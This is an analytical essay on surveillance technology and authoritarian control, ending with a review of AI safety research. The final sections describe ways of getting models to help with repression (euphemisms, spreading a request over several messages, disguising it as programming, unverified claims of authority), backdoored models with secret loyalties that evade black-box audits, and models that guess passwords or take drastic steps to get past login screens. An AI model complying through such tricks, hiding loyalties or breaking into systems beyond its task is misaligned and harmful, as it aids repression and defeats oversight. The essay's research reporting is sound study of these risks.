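In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, in central China, used the health codes against bank depositors. Several rural banks had frozen their customers' savings, and depositors were travelling to the city to protest. Many found that their codes had turned red although they had no infection or known contact. A red code kept people off trains and out of hotels, and could send them into quarantine. An official inquiry found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, some of whom had not come to the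 province.

This is the closest known case to that of the tenants' organiser and her rejected pass. Without needing new software, officials used a system that already controlled access to an entire city against people who planned to protest. The misuse came to light within days because so many people with the same grievance got the same result and discussed it online. After a public outcry, the city punished five officials. If they had turned only 20 codes red, among people who didn't know each other, they might well have got away with it.

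### What language models add

The Xinjiang app relies heavily on menus, which suited software that could do little with an officer's written notes. Language models can read such notes, along with complaints, court files and private messages, and pick out whatever they are instructed to find. *The Party's AI* (ASPI, 2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, finds that China's ruling party uses these models to automate censorship, extend surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. According to a summary by StratNews Global, the institute tested Chinese models on 200 politically sensitive images and found several layers of censorship. The summary also reports that AI is spreading through policing, courts and prisons. The Human Rights Foundation (2025), which campaigns against authoritarian governments, supported the research.

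Some of the new uses are ordinary office work. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI employees" to do jobs such as checking documents and forwarding residents' requests. They are based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and each has a human "guardian" who is responsible for its work.

At least one proposed system would extend the Xinjiang method. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT for help with the proposal. The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. The request does not show that anyone built it.

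### Zero Trust and the officials who switched it off

Chinese officials have had more success than Uyghurs in getting rid of a system that watched them. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the party's own disciplinary bodies developed Zero Trust to detect corruption. Chen reports in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (2019) that it could compare records from more than 150 protected government databases. It looked for events such as a sudden rise in an official's savings, or a government contract in the name of a relative or friend. It estimated the chance that an event was corrupt and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a set level. It could also request satellite images to check whether a village had built the road it had received money for.

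Between 2012 and early 2019, Zero Trust caught 8,721 officials. A few went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. The experiment covered only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area. The researchers had chosen poor and remote places to avoid provoking powerful officials. Over roughly the same period, the party disciplined more than 1.4 million people. Zero Trust accounted for about 0.6% of the cases in about 1% of the area, which doesn't suggest that it found far more corruption than ordinary inspectors did, although the trial areas may have had fewer officials than average.

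By early 2019 several local governments in Hunan province had switched Zero Trust off. One of the researchers told Chen that these governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". Others had questioned whether any law allowed a machine to search sensitive databases, a fair objection that would apply equally to the platform in Xinjiang. Zero Trust also couldn't show how it reached its conclusions, so inspectors had to check each one and made the final decision.

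Chen relies largely on unnamed researchers, and the local governments did not give their own reasons. Zero Trust and the Xinjiang platform used similar methods, and each served a campaign that Xi had already begun. But local officials controlled the databases that Zero Trust needed and could end the trial, while the people in the Xinjiang platform's records had no control over anything it depended on. A surveillance system's survival may therefore depend more on whether the people it watches can shut it down than on its accuracy or legality.

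The central authorities are still pursuing the idea. Yang (2026) reports in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* that the party's top disciplinary body called in January 2026 for more use of AI and big data against corruption. A newer system in Zhejiang province looks for suspicious patterns in bids for public contracts. Its alerts led investigators to Feng Jiang, a state property administrator who had taken bribes from bidders, according to *China to Deploy AI to Detect Corruption in Bidding on Public Projects*. This system might be easier to keep in use because monitoring contracts threatens fewer officials than monitoring their families' bank accounts.

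### Joined-up data in the United States

The US government holds many of the same kinds of records as the Xinjiang authorities, but Congress has limited how agencies share them. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars an agency from sharing a person's file without consent unless a listed exception applies. Stricter rules protect tax records.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another and to give full access to officials he or the agencies designated. The order's stated purpose was to prevent waste, fraud and abuse. This is a reasonable aim, since a government that can't compare its own records may keep paying pensions to people who have died.

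Immigration enforcement soon became one of the main uses. In April 2025 the tax agency, the IRS, agreed to supply addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people. In November a federal judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, halted the arrangement after finding that the IRS had unlawfully handed over the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers. In August 2025 another judge, Vince Chhabria, barred ICE from using records from Medicaid, the health care program for people on low incomes, in the states that had sued. In December he ruled that ICE could have basic details such as addresses, but not medical information.

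American courts can therefore overrule the government when it combines data, which Chinese courts can't do in practice. But American courts usually act late. By the time a judge orders an agency to stop using an address, officers may already have gone there.

ICE has also bought software to connect the data with arrests. In April 2025 it gave Palantir, a data-analysis company, a contract worth about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. The system is meant to help officers choose whom to deport, follow each case through to removal, and record in near real time who has left the country.

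In an Oregon court case, an ICE officer testified that a Palantir app called ELITE maps where potential targets may live and scores how reliable each address is. The court also heard that officers had scanned a detained woman's face twice with another app, Mobile Fortify, and got two different names. In February 2026 the judge restricted warrantless arrests in Oregon. The public would know much less about either app if the officers had not had to explain their actions in court, a requirement that does not apply to software.

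As in Xinjiang, the policy came first. Trump had campaigned on mass deportation, and the government says it is enforcing laws Congress passed. The two cases also differ greatly, because people in the United States can hire lawyers, sue the government and vote it out. But most immigrants facing deportation can't vote, and many can't afford a lawyer, so these protections are weakest for the people the system is most likely to affect.

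### Does the type of government matter?

*From Democracies to Autocracies* compares the Xinjiang platform with five other systems, most of them in democracies. It follows each through ten stages, from the original idea to its present use. The researchers expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ clearly between types of government, but found the same ones in democracies and autocracies.

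| System | What it does | Main weakness in oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Flock, United States | Reads number plates for police, businesses and residents' associations | Police must give a reason for each search, but often enter something vague |
| Face-recognition vans, United Kingdom | Look for suspects in the street | Officers largely decide for themselves what is proportionate |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Looked for welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
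| Lavender, Israel | Recommended people in Gaza as military targets | Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target |
| Sfera, Moscow | Recognises faces on the metro | Russian law exempts police and security services from limits on biometric data |

Moscow introduced Sfera as a quicker way to pay for the metro, but by 2022 the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Some previous protesters also reported being arrested ahead of public holidays, before any protest had taken place. Israel's army defends Lavender by saying that analysts check every target against international law, but according to investigative reports, they often checked little more than whether the target was male.

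The paper also finds that scattered systems can be as hard to control as centralised ones. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and the company, its customers and the police can each blame the others for misuse. This qualifies the case against a single controller. Splitting a city's cameras among a hundred owners does little to protect people if the police can search all the footage at once, and it leaves the public with no single operator to complain about.

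Only SlimmeCheck was formally shut down. Amsterdam had tested it before relying on it, brought in outside evaluators and published the results. When the results showed that it was biased against some applicants and performed worse than the existing method, officials could drop it without much embarrassment.

The study's comparison of democracies and autocracies is evidence that an elected government doesn't automatically make such a system safe, but it can't show that the two types of government are equally dangerous. It covers six systems and examines features that help authoritarian practices, leaving those that restrain them to later research. If it had also counted independent courts, newspapers and elections, the two types of government would probably have looked less alike.

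### Handing over the paperwork

A government can also automate its ordinary administration. In 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to hand half of its federal operations within two years to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of several steps without a person directing each one. In 2025 the country had set up an office to use AI in drafting laws, which the government expected to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The government says its aims are speed and better services.

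How much power ministers give up by handing half of all operations to agents depends on which operations they hand over. If agents renew car registrations while officials decide every disputed case, ministers will give up almost none. They would give up much more if agents decided who may live in the country. About nine in ten residents are foreigners, and most need a valid visa to stay. An agent that kept delaying one person's visa renewal could force them to leave without a visit from the police.

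Ministers and the rulers of the seven emirates could overrule the agents. The public has less influence, because the Federal National Council, the country's parliament, can only advise, and foreign residents have no vote. The government has long suppressed opposition by banning political parties and imprisoning critics, and it could use automated administration for the same purpose, although the plan is not in itself repressive.

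Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that such systems can do harm even in a democracy whose government has no wish to repress anyone. From 2015, the scheme compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their annual income from tax records, averaged evenly over the year. This made people with irregular work appear to have been overpaid. The government sent them demands for money and left them to prove that they owed nothing, much as people flagged in Xinjiang stayed under suspicion until an officer ruled it out. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Although the averaging was simple arithmetic, stopping it took four years and a challenge in the federal court.

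## Statistical studies of surveillance technology and political freedom

The government had decided on a crackdown in Xinjiang before the police had their platform, so we can't tell from that case how much the software added. Comparing many places might show it, but police buy surveillance technology where they expect trouble, so the cities with the most of it may also have the most protests, even if it works well. Researchers therefore look for differences between places that have little to do with how much unrest those places already had.

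### Facial recognition and protest in China

For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from firms that make facial-recognition AI. They found 28,023 contracts with police forces and other public security bodies. In one, from 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. It recorded 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

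They first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition. When a prefecture (an administrative area, usually centred on a city) had more unrest than usual, its police bought more of the technology in the following quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies) went with a rise in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations.

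Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but which nobody controls. They combined 18 weather measurements with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, and used a program to find the combinations that best predicted local unrest. They then counted only the unrest that the program had predicted. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38, which is probably too high. The method splits the data at random, and they report in a footnote that the median estimate across 100 random splits was 0.24.

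Beraja and colleagues also tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. They compared the effect of weather that tends to bring unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought a lot of facial recognition and in those whose police had bought little. An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of facial recognition cut the weather's effect by a quarter. If such weather would bring eight extra incidents to a prefecture with an average stock, it would bring about six to one with the larger stock. A similar increase in the combined stock of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference.

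These estimates are imprecise. The main result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in two of its four versions. In the first version, the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a cut of about half.

Unlike the weather, the amount of facial recognition a police force owns is not a matter of luck, and forces that buy a lot of it may be better organised or harsher in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked some of these possibilities. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not significantly weaken the effect of the weather on unrest, as it might have if well-run places simply had more technology and less unrest. Past unrest and local leaders' chances of promotion made no clear difference either. These checks make a coincidence less likely, though police might still have adopted another method, such as paying more informants, at the same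 time as the software. The weather also predicts unrest poorly unless there is unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Part of the variation therefore comes from national waves of protest, and the prefectures that join them may differ from the rest.

In the two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm also released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Its chance of starting to export tripled. Firms released more software for shops and other commercial customers as well as for the government. A likely reason is that police work gives a firm access to huge amounts of video, and an algorithm trained on it can serve other customers too. Firms without contracts don't seem to have lost business as a result.

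Repression may therefore help to pay for the technology that makes later repression easier. Eddie Yang's work on censorship suggests instead that repression hinders the technology, because frightened people hide their opinions and leave the AI less to learn from. Both can be true, because people can hide their opinions much more easily than their faces. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

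### More police, less welfare

Selectorate theory predicts that rulers who need fewer supporters will spend less on public goods. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, makes a similar prediction based on what rulers know. In Xu's theory, a dictator faces a few radicals, who might organise a protest, and many moderates, who might join it. If the police can't tell them apart, the dictator's best option is to keep the moderates content with pensions and hospitals. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, the dictator can arrest them and spend less on everybody else.

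Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China introduced in stages. The first stage connected population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a petitioner on the blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing, the system notified the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005, while about 280 others took longer.

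Xu compared how spending changed in the counties of the early prefectures with how it changed elsewhere. This method, difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between counties and trends that affect the whole country. It works only if spending in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as it roughly had before 2005.

Counties with the finished system spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. A second method, which allows for the possibility that counties already spending more on security got the system sooner, gives an increase of 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as the upper and lower limits of the effect. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but by about 31 million yuan less per county than elsewhere. The combined shortfall in welfare, education and farming was more than 1.5 times the extra security spending,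 so the counties weren't just moving money from those budgets to security.

The second stage added street cameras, which came into service in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners using a database kept by a US congressional commission. A pilot county detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than it would have without the cameras, a large rise compared with the average of 0.13 for all counties. This amounts to about 60 more known prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, though the database surely misses many people.

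The evidence that the cameras reduced public goods is weaker. The number of hospital beds grew by 2.4% less in the pilot counties, but pupil numbers and welfare centres barely differed. Xu also found that grain and cotton harvests grew more slowly there, and takes this as a sign of less support for farmers. It could also mean that the pilot counties were turning farmland into suburbs faster than other counties.

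The results cover a short period. The spending data stop in 2007, two years after the first stage was complete, and the gap in political prisoners had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, which would be a success for the regime, or that people may have learned to hide from surveillance, which would be a partial failure. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

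If Xu is right, surveillance also harms people the police never look at. For example, a city that can identify the person organising a building's tenants has less reason to repair her neighbours' flats.

### What happens when other countries buy it

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. The paper compares these sales with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genetic equipment, to find out whether surveillance AI is a special case.

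Among the hundred largest economies, mature democracies bought more surveillance AI on average, largely because they are richer. But after adjusting for other technologies and for the buyer's wealth and distance, Chinese firms were 22 percentage points more likely to sell it to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American firms were no more likely to sell it to autocracies or weak democracies than to mature ones.

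Autocracies and weak democracies were about seven percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year with one standard deviation more unrest, although the margin of error in the simplest version of the analysis just includes zero. They did not buy more of China's other technologies in those years, and mature democracies were no more likely to buy its surveillance AI when unrest rose.

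The effects of the purchases are harder to determine. Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Beraja and colleagues think that both may result from a government's decision to increase its political control, and they do not treat the decline as an effect of the technology. They found that imports of Chinese weapons also rose at such times. Buying American systems during unrest was associated with a similar but less certain decline, so the supplier's nationality may matter less than the buyer's intentions.

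They also counted how many of these countries later became consolidated democracies. Only one of the 21 that had bought more than the median amount during unrest did, compared with five of the 23 that had bought less. If the purchases made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11% of the time. The result is suggestive, but only six countries became consolidated democracies, too few to show that surveillance AI keeps dictators in power.

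*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by Carter and Carter, compared countries that received technology from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, with weighted combinations of similar countries that had not. It found that the technology's effect depends on the institutions a country already has. In the version of the paper that covers Africa, Huawei's technology led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns and targeted repression in autocracies. In democracies it may have slightly reduced human rights abuses, though this result was less consistent.

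*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, disagrees with much of this. It argues that most buyers have fairly harmless motives and that China sells surveillance products to win friends rather than to spread its political system. Its analysis, which also uses GDELT, finds little evidence that the products reduce unrest and suggests that they may increase protest in the short term. By contrast, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) found that digital repression, a broader category than surveillance cameras, lowers the risk of protest in dictatorships. The evidence on whether surveillance technology reduces unrest outside China is therefore less settled than the evidence on who buys it.

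Political freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth consecutive year, according to Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries' political rights and civil liberties. V-Dem counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of that year, the first autocratic majority in over two decades. Facial recognition did not start the decline that Freedom House measures, which began in 2006, well before police forces could buy software that reliably recognised faces in a crowd. Surveillance AI may be making the decline worse, but the trend alone can't show that.

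### Fear, habit and approval

Surveillance can also reduce protest without arrests, if people who think they are being watched stay at home. Xu (2022) reports that both digital surveillance and surveillance by human agents deter Chinese citizens from taking part in politics. Xu bases this finding on an experiment, supplemented with a national survey and a study of the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion. Xu expects digital surveillance to spread quickly without much resistance because it is less intrusive than human surveillance.

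The fear that surveillance creates may wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, used two Chinese pilot projects that happened to coincide with national social surveys. People became considerably more compliant when the surveillance was new. The effect then shrank, and strengthening the surveillance did not restore it. Chen and Zhan think people get used to being watched and work out which rules they can still break safely. This would also fit the second explanation for Xu's vanishing gap in political prisoners.

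Surveillance can also drive people to protest, according to research cited by Krakowski (2022), who writes about secret police in countries such as Belarus and Russia. A controller who delays people's cars and rejects their passes might avoid this reaction, because few people would realise that anyone was watching them.

People in democracies censor themselves too. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013, even though reading them was legal and most readers had no reason to expect the police to investigate them.

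Many people in China approve of surveillance. *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities* found that residents felt safer where the government spent more on police cameras. Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, ran a survey experiment in which some people read a government message about how digital surveillance helps care for children and the elderly. Their support for expanding surveillance rose by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. Many of those surveyed did not expect to become targets, and about 46% said they had no interest in petitions or protests. The survey included few people from regions such as Xinjiang, where people might have answered very differently if they had felt able to answer.

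These studies are all about politics and obedience. None of them measured whether people under surveillance come to dress, worship or spend their evenings more alike, so they don't directly support the claim that a single controller would make a society less diverse.

### Do governments need fewer people?

Police records give some support to the claim that machines let a ruler do without other people's cooperation. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. One would expect both changes if software were replacing some of the people who watch the streets.

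But someone still has to act on what the software finds. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, separates the two jobs more clearly than earlier research did. The researchers used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-level photographs of China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The number of cameras alone made no reliable difference to how many protests a city had. In the most heavily watched places, cameras reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests seem to have moved a few streets away.

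This is probably because people can avoid places with cameras, while facial recognition helps police identify whom to visit before a protest starts. The finding supports the one in *AI-tocracy*, but the two are not fully independent because both rely on purchases by Chinese cities. It is also only an association, since cities with more unrest may differ from quieter ones in other ways.

Neighbourhood workers make most of the visits. Guo interviewed some of them in China and found that many neighbourhoods give them a monthly score out of ten. They lose one point for failing to visit a person on the watch list, but two to five for failing to settle a complaint before it turns into collective action. In Guo's statistical analysis, complaints were less likely to grow into unrest where there were more of these workers, but more cameras had no such effect. Unlike cameras, the workers can promise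 an angry tenant that the landlord will fix the boiler, or warn her what will happen if she complains again.

These workers may also neglect their duties, and local governments now use technology to watch them too. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang, who analysed 51,611 government contracts. The workers carry phones that report their location, and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that monitored the workers digitally had fewer protests. Zhang argues that monitoring the workers is cheaper than watching the whole population and that the public accepts it more readily.

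So the technology seems to do more to make a ruler's helpers obedient than to replace them. Gunitsky and Schneier described both possibilities. The difference matters because a neighbourhood worker whose phone tracks every patrol can still warn a friend, or join a protest if the regime looks weak. A fall in police hiring is a first sign of replacement, but rulers who hire fewer officers are still far from governing without them.

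### How far the results reach

Most of these studies measure what governments bought, but a police force may never switch a system on, or may use it mainly to catch thieves. If many systems sit idle, the ones in use could have a stronger effect than the estimates suggest. The contracts also don't show what happened to any particular person after a camera recognised them, though the leaked files from Xinjiang sometimes do.

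Counting protests from news reports creates a different problem, because a city that gets better at suppressing protest may also get better at keeping it out of the news. Software such as GDELT's would record a decline whether protests became rarer or only went unreported. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that their results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. Censorship is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect. Even an accurate count would measure freedom imperfectly, because protests also become rarer when a government fixes what people were complaining about.

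China was a one-party state before this technology existed, so the Chinese studies can show how a dictatorship gets better at preventing protest, but they show little about how a democracy might become a dictatorship. The export research is more relevant to that question, and so far it suggests that mature democracies can buy the same systems without their elections getting measurably worse. However, its data end in 2021, and the systems those democracies bought could not control physical access to places.

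The systems in these studies helped officials find people, but did not control cars, robots or locks. Officials still had to knock on people's doors or stop their train journeys themselves. A controller who could cancel a journey remotely would not need officials to stop it. This might make surveillance much more effective at preventing protest, but nobody can estimate how much more from data on cameras.

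Chinese police divided their contracts among 1,095 facial-recognition firms, so whatever fall in protest Beraja and colleagues detected did not depend on a single supplier. Competition between the firms gave protesters no obvious protection, since all of them were selling to the police.

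## Experiments on whether AI models obey, refuse or conceal loyalties

The neighbourhood workers who visit China's petitioners can skip a visit or warn a friend. A language model that took over their work could also refuse an order, but that would depend largely on how its maker had trained it. Researchers have begun to test whether models refuse by asking them to help people gain power over others. They have also planted hidden loyalties in models to see whether auditors can find them.

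### Asking for power

For *PowerBench* (2026), Martorell, Brau and colleagues used language models to write 576 requests for advice, set in places such as governments, markets and workplaces. In some requests the user wants to gain power without taking it from anyone, in some the user wants another party to lose power, and in others the user wants to take that party's power. Another 192 requests shift no power but touch on subjects models often avoid, such as dark fiction. The researchers gave all the requests to 24 models, half American and half Chinese.

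| What the user wants | Average share refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To make another party lose power | 14.5% |
| To take power from another party | 23.6% |
| To take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| To take power from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Something sensitive that shifts no power | 20.3% |

Every model refused power grabs most often and harmless self-advancement least often. Refusal rates for the power-shifting requests ranged from 1% to 35% depending on the model, so a person turned down by one model can often get help from another.

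These figures are weak evidence of whether models would assist a coup, because none of the requests involves illegal means. Models should probably help with some of the requests. For example, an opposition party that wins an election takes power from the government, and a model that refused to advise the party would protect whoever was already in office.

The odds that a model would refuse to help users take power roughly doubled when the users said they were AI agents. Such refusals could restrain a single controller made up of many AI systems that give each other orders, unless the systems pose as people.

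### Disguising the request

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall used requests that are much harder to defend. In March 2026 he tested five models on 138 scenarios, including building a mass surveillance system and hiding an AI model's safety problems from inspectors. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Grok, for example, designed a court reform that would end judicial independence "while appearing to modernize the judiciary".

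Euphemisms made the models comply somewhat more often. Spreading a request over several messages didn't make Claude or GPT more compliant, but Grok's resistance dropped sharply and DeepSeek complied every time. Disguising the request as a routine programming task worked best. When Hall asked the models to make small changes to software whose repressive purpose was obvious from the code, all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for.

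The programming result is the most worrying one for the imaginary city, because someone who wants to keep the tenants' organiser out of a hall would probably ask for a new rule in the door software rather than for help with oppression.

Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* gives July 2026 results for 20 models on 103 scenarios that Hall had held back. Claude Fable 5 resisted 91% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 85%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12%. The scenarios included 24 programming tasks that become harmful step by step, of which Fable 5 resisted 22. Much of the apparently rapid progress since March may come from the change of scenarios, because Opus 4.6, which had complied with nearly all the programming tasks in March, resisted 71% of the new ones. The article also contradicts itself about Llama 4 Maverick, which it lists as resisting 0% of requests overall but 100% of direct ones.

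According to Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, Anthropic now uses the test directly to train and evaluate its models. Anthropic says only that Hall's work inspired one of its measures, "Undermining liberal democracy", which covers help with coups, election tampering and political surveillance. Training on such scenarios may well make a model safer, but it also makes a good score harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to recognize this kind of test. Hall wants more scenarios, and wants developers to keep them hidden from the models.

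### Claiming authority

A would-be dictator would probably claim to be acting officially. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports on about 4,100 sessions in which another AI model probed for bad behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than the earlier Opus 5 to accept claims of authority that it couldn't verify. A model with this weakness might lock a hall because it received an unverified message that the police had ordered it.

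A model that rejected every claim of official authority would be of little use to a fire brigade. The operator could instead require official orders to come through a channel that the software can authenticate. That would stop impostors, but it would not stop a police chief from misusing a genuine login.

People can also keep asking after a model refuses. If a model randomly refused a request 95% of the time, someone who asked 50 times would have a 92% chance of getting help at least once. Real refusals are less random, but PowerBench records only a model's first answer, so it probably understates what a persistent user could obtain.

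The company that makes a model doesn't need any of these tricks. In testing, Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the safeguards. Whoever controls such a version can use it without having to deceive the public one. A government can also retrain an open model to stop refusing. Hall writes that the chief executive of a leading AI company, or a powerful official, will always be able to get around a model's guardrails. Refusals therefore restrain ordinary customers much more than they restrain the people most able to seize power.

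### Planting a loyalty and looking for it

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration of a lasting hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave one year, but to insert security flaws when it gave a later one. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and training the models on prompts designed to expose it could teach them to hide it better. However, the behaviour was a backdoor, which is simpler than a secret loyalty.

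In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could uncover an AI model's hidden objective. The company trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. Access to the model's workings and training data seems to have mattered a great deal, although four teams are too few to say how much.

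In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first models with a narrow loyalty to a particular person. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to favour a certain politician. When a user has extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encourages the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations where it was supposed to. It appeared in at most 1 in 40 conversations when the user lacked such views, and in at most 1 in 100 when the views favoured a different politician.

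The auditors could only exchange text with the models. They used five techniques, ranging from asking direct questions to writing the start of a model's answer and letting the model continue.

| What the auditors knew | Success rate of each technique |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| What sets off this loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0% |
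| Whom it serves, but not what sets it off | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

Each figure comes from only 30 responses, and zero successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 10%. But an automated auditor that held longer conversations also couldn't distinguish the disloyal models from normal ones unless it knew both whom they served and what triggered them. Even with this information, the results were unclear, because the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of sessions without the training.

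Auditors could test a list of public figures whom the model might secretly serve, but with 200 figures, 100 possible circumstances and 20 sessions for each combination, they would need 400,000 sessions. If they were tipped off about whom the model serves, they would need only 2,000.

Examining the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations into ordinary ones and had another AI model rate how alarming each conversation was in random samples of 100. When one conversation in eight was harmful, five of the seven rated most alarming were harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, one of the three conversations given the highest rating was harmful. A sample of 100 would contain about three harmful conversations on average at that rate, so the check probably missed most of them, but finding one is enough to start an investigation.

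This is reassuring if an intruder or a rogue employee planted the loyalty. It is less reassuring if the chief executive ordered it, as Davidson and colleagues fear, because the company holds the training data and can decide who sees it. Lamerton and Roger also warn that other researchers have found ways to make harmful training data look harmless.

Planted deception is no longer easy to discover for auditors who can only talk to the model, contrary to what Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025. However, the models in Lamerton and Roger's study were small, and they encouraged other people to act instead of working towards a goal themselves over months. Their loyalty appeared less reliably in unfamiliar conversations, and instilling it took about 60,000 training conversations, while a simple backdoor takes fewer than 1,000 examples. Lamerton and Roger also did not examine the models' internal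 workings. Other researchers have used fairly simple tools to find signs of sleeper agents in the internal workings of models.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rates the risk that someone has deliberately made its models misaligned as low. Outsiders can't easily check this. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

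### From a chat window to a robot dog

A model's refusal only matters if the model could have done the job. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 test of how much the company's AI, Claude, could help people operate a robot. Anthropic divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams that had to program four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. Only one team could use Claude.

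Anthropic reports that the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. Claude's team took about half as long on average and wrote roughly nine times as much code. It was better at connecting to the robot and detecting the ball, while the other team did better at some manual steering. Because there were only two teams, one unusually good programmer could account for much of the gap.

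Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone. Ilie, Freeman and Troy, who later repeated the experiment at Anthropic, write that it got stuck working out how to connect to the robot, as the team without Claude had. In the repeat, Opus 4.7 worked without human help. It matched or exceeded what both teams had achieved on the tasks tested, with far less code than the team using Claude had written. Benzinga reports that Opus 4.7 still couldn't control the robot accurately enough to push the ball back to the start, and that Anthropic doesn't regard robotics as solved. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" but gave no figures.

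Language models also performed poorly in Butter-Bench, a 2025 test in which the company Andon Labs had them direct a robot vacuum cleaner through household errands such as delivering butter. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%.

Clumsiness limits a robot guard more than it limits a single controller. Guiding a beach ball takes constant small corrections, but rejecting a pass or sending a car to the wrong street takes one command. A model that can find the right system and log in to it could already do much of what the controller of the imaginary city does.

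Logging in may not be much of an obstacle either. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen, without supplying a password. Every model tried to guess the password every time, and in about a fifth of attempts Mythos 5.1 tried something more drastic. Flawed training exercises had rewarded this behaviour, and Anthropic has since withdrawn about half of the exercises of this kind. The models were only trying to finish the task, but an agent that a tenant had asked to warm up her flat might break into the whole building's controls for the same reason.

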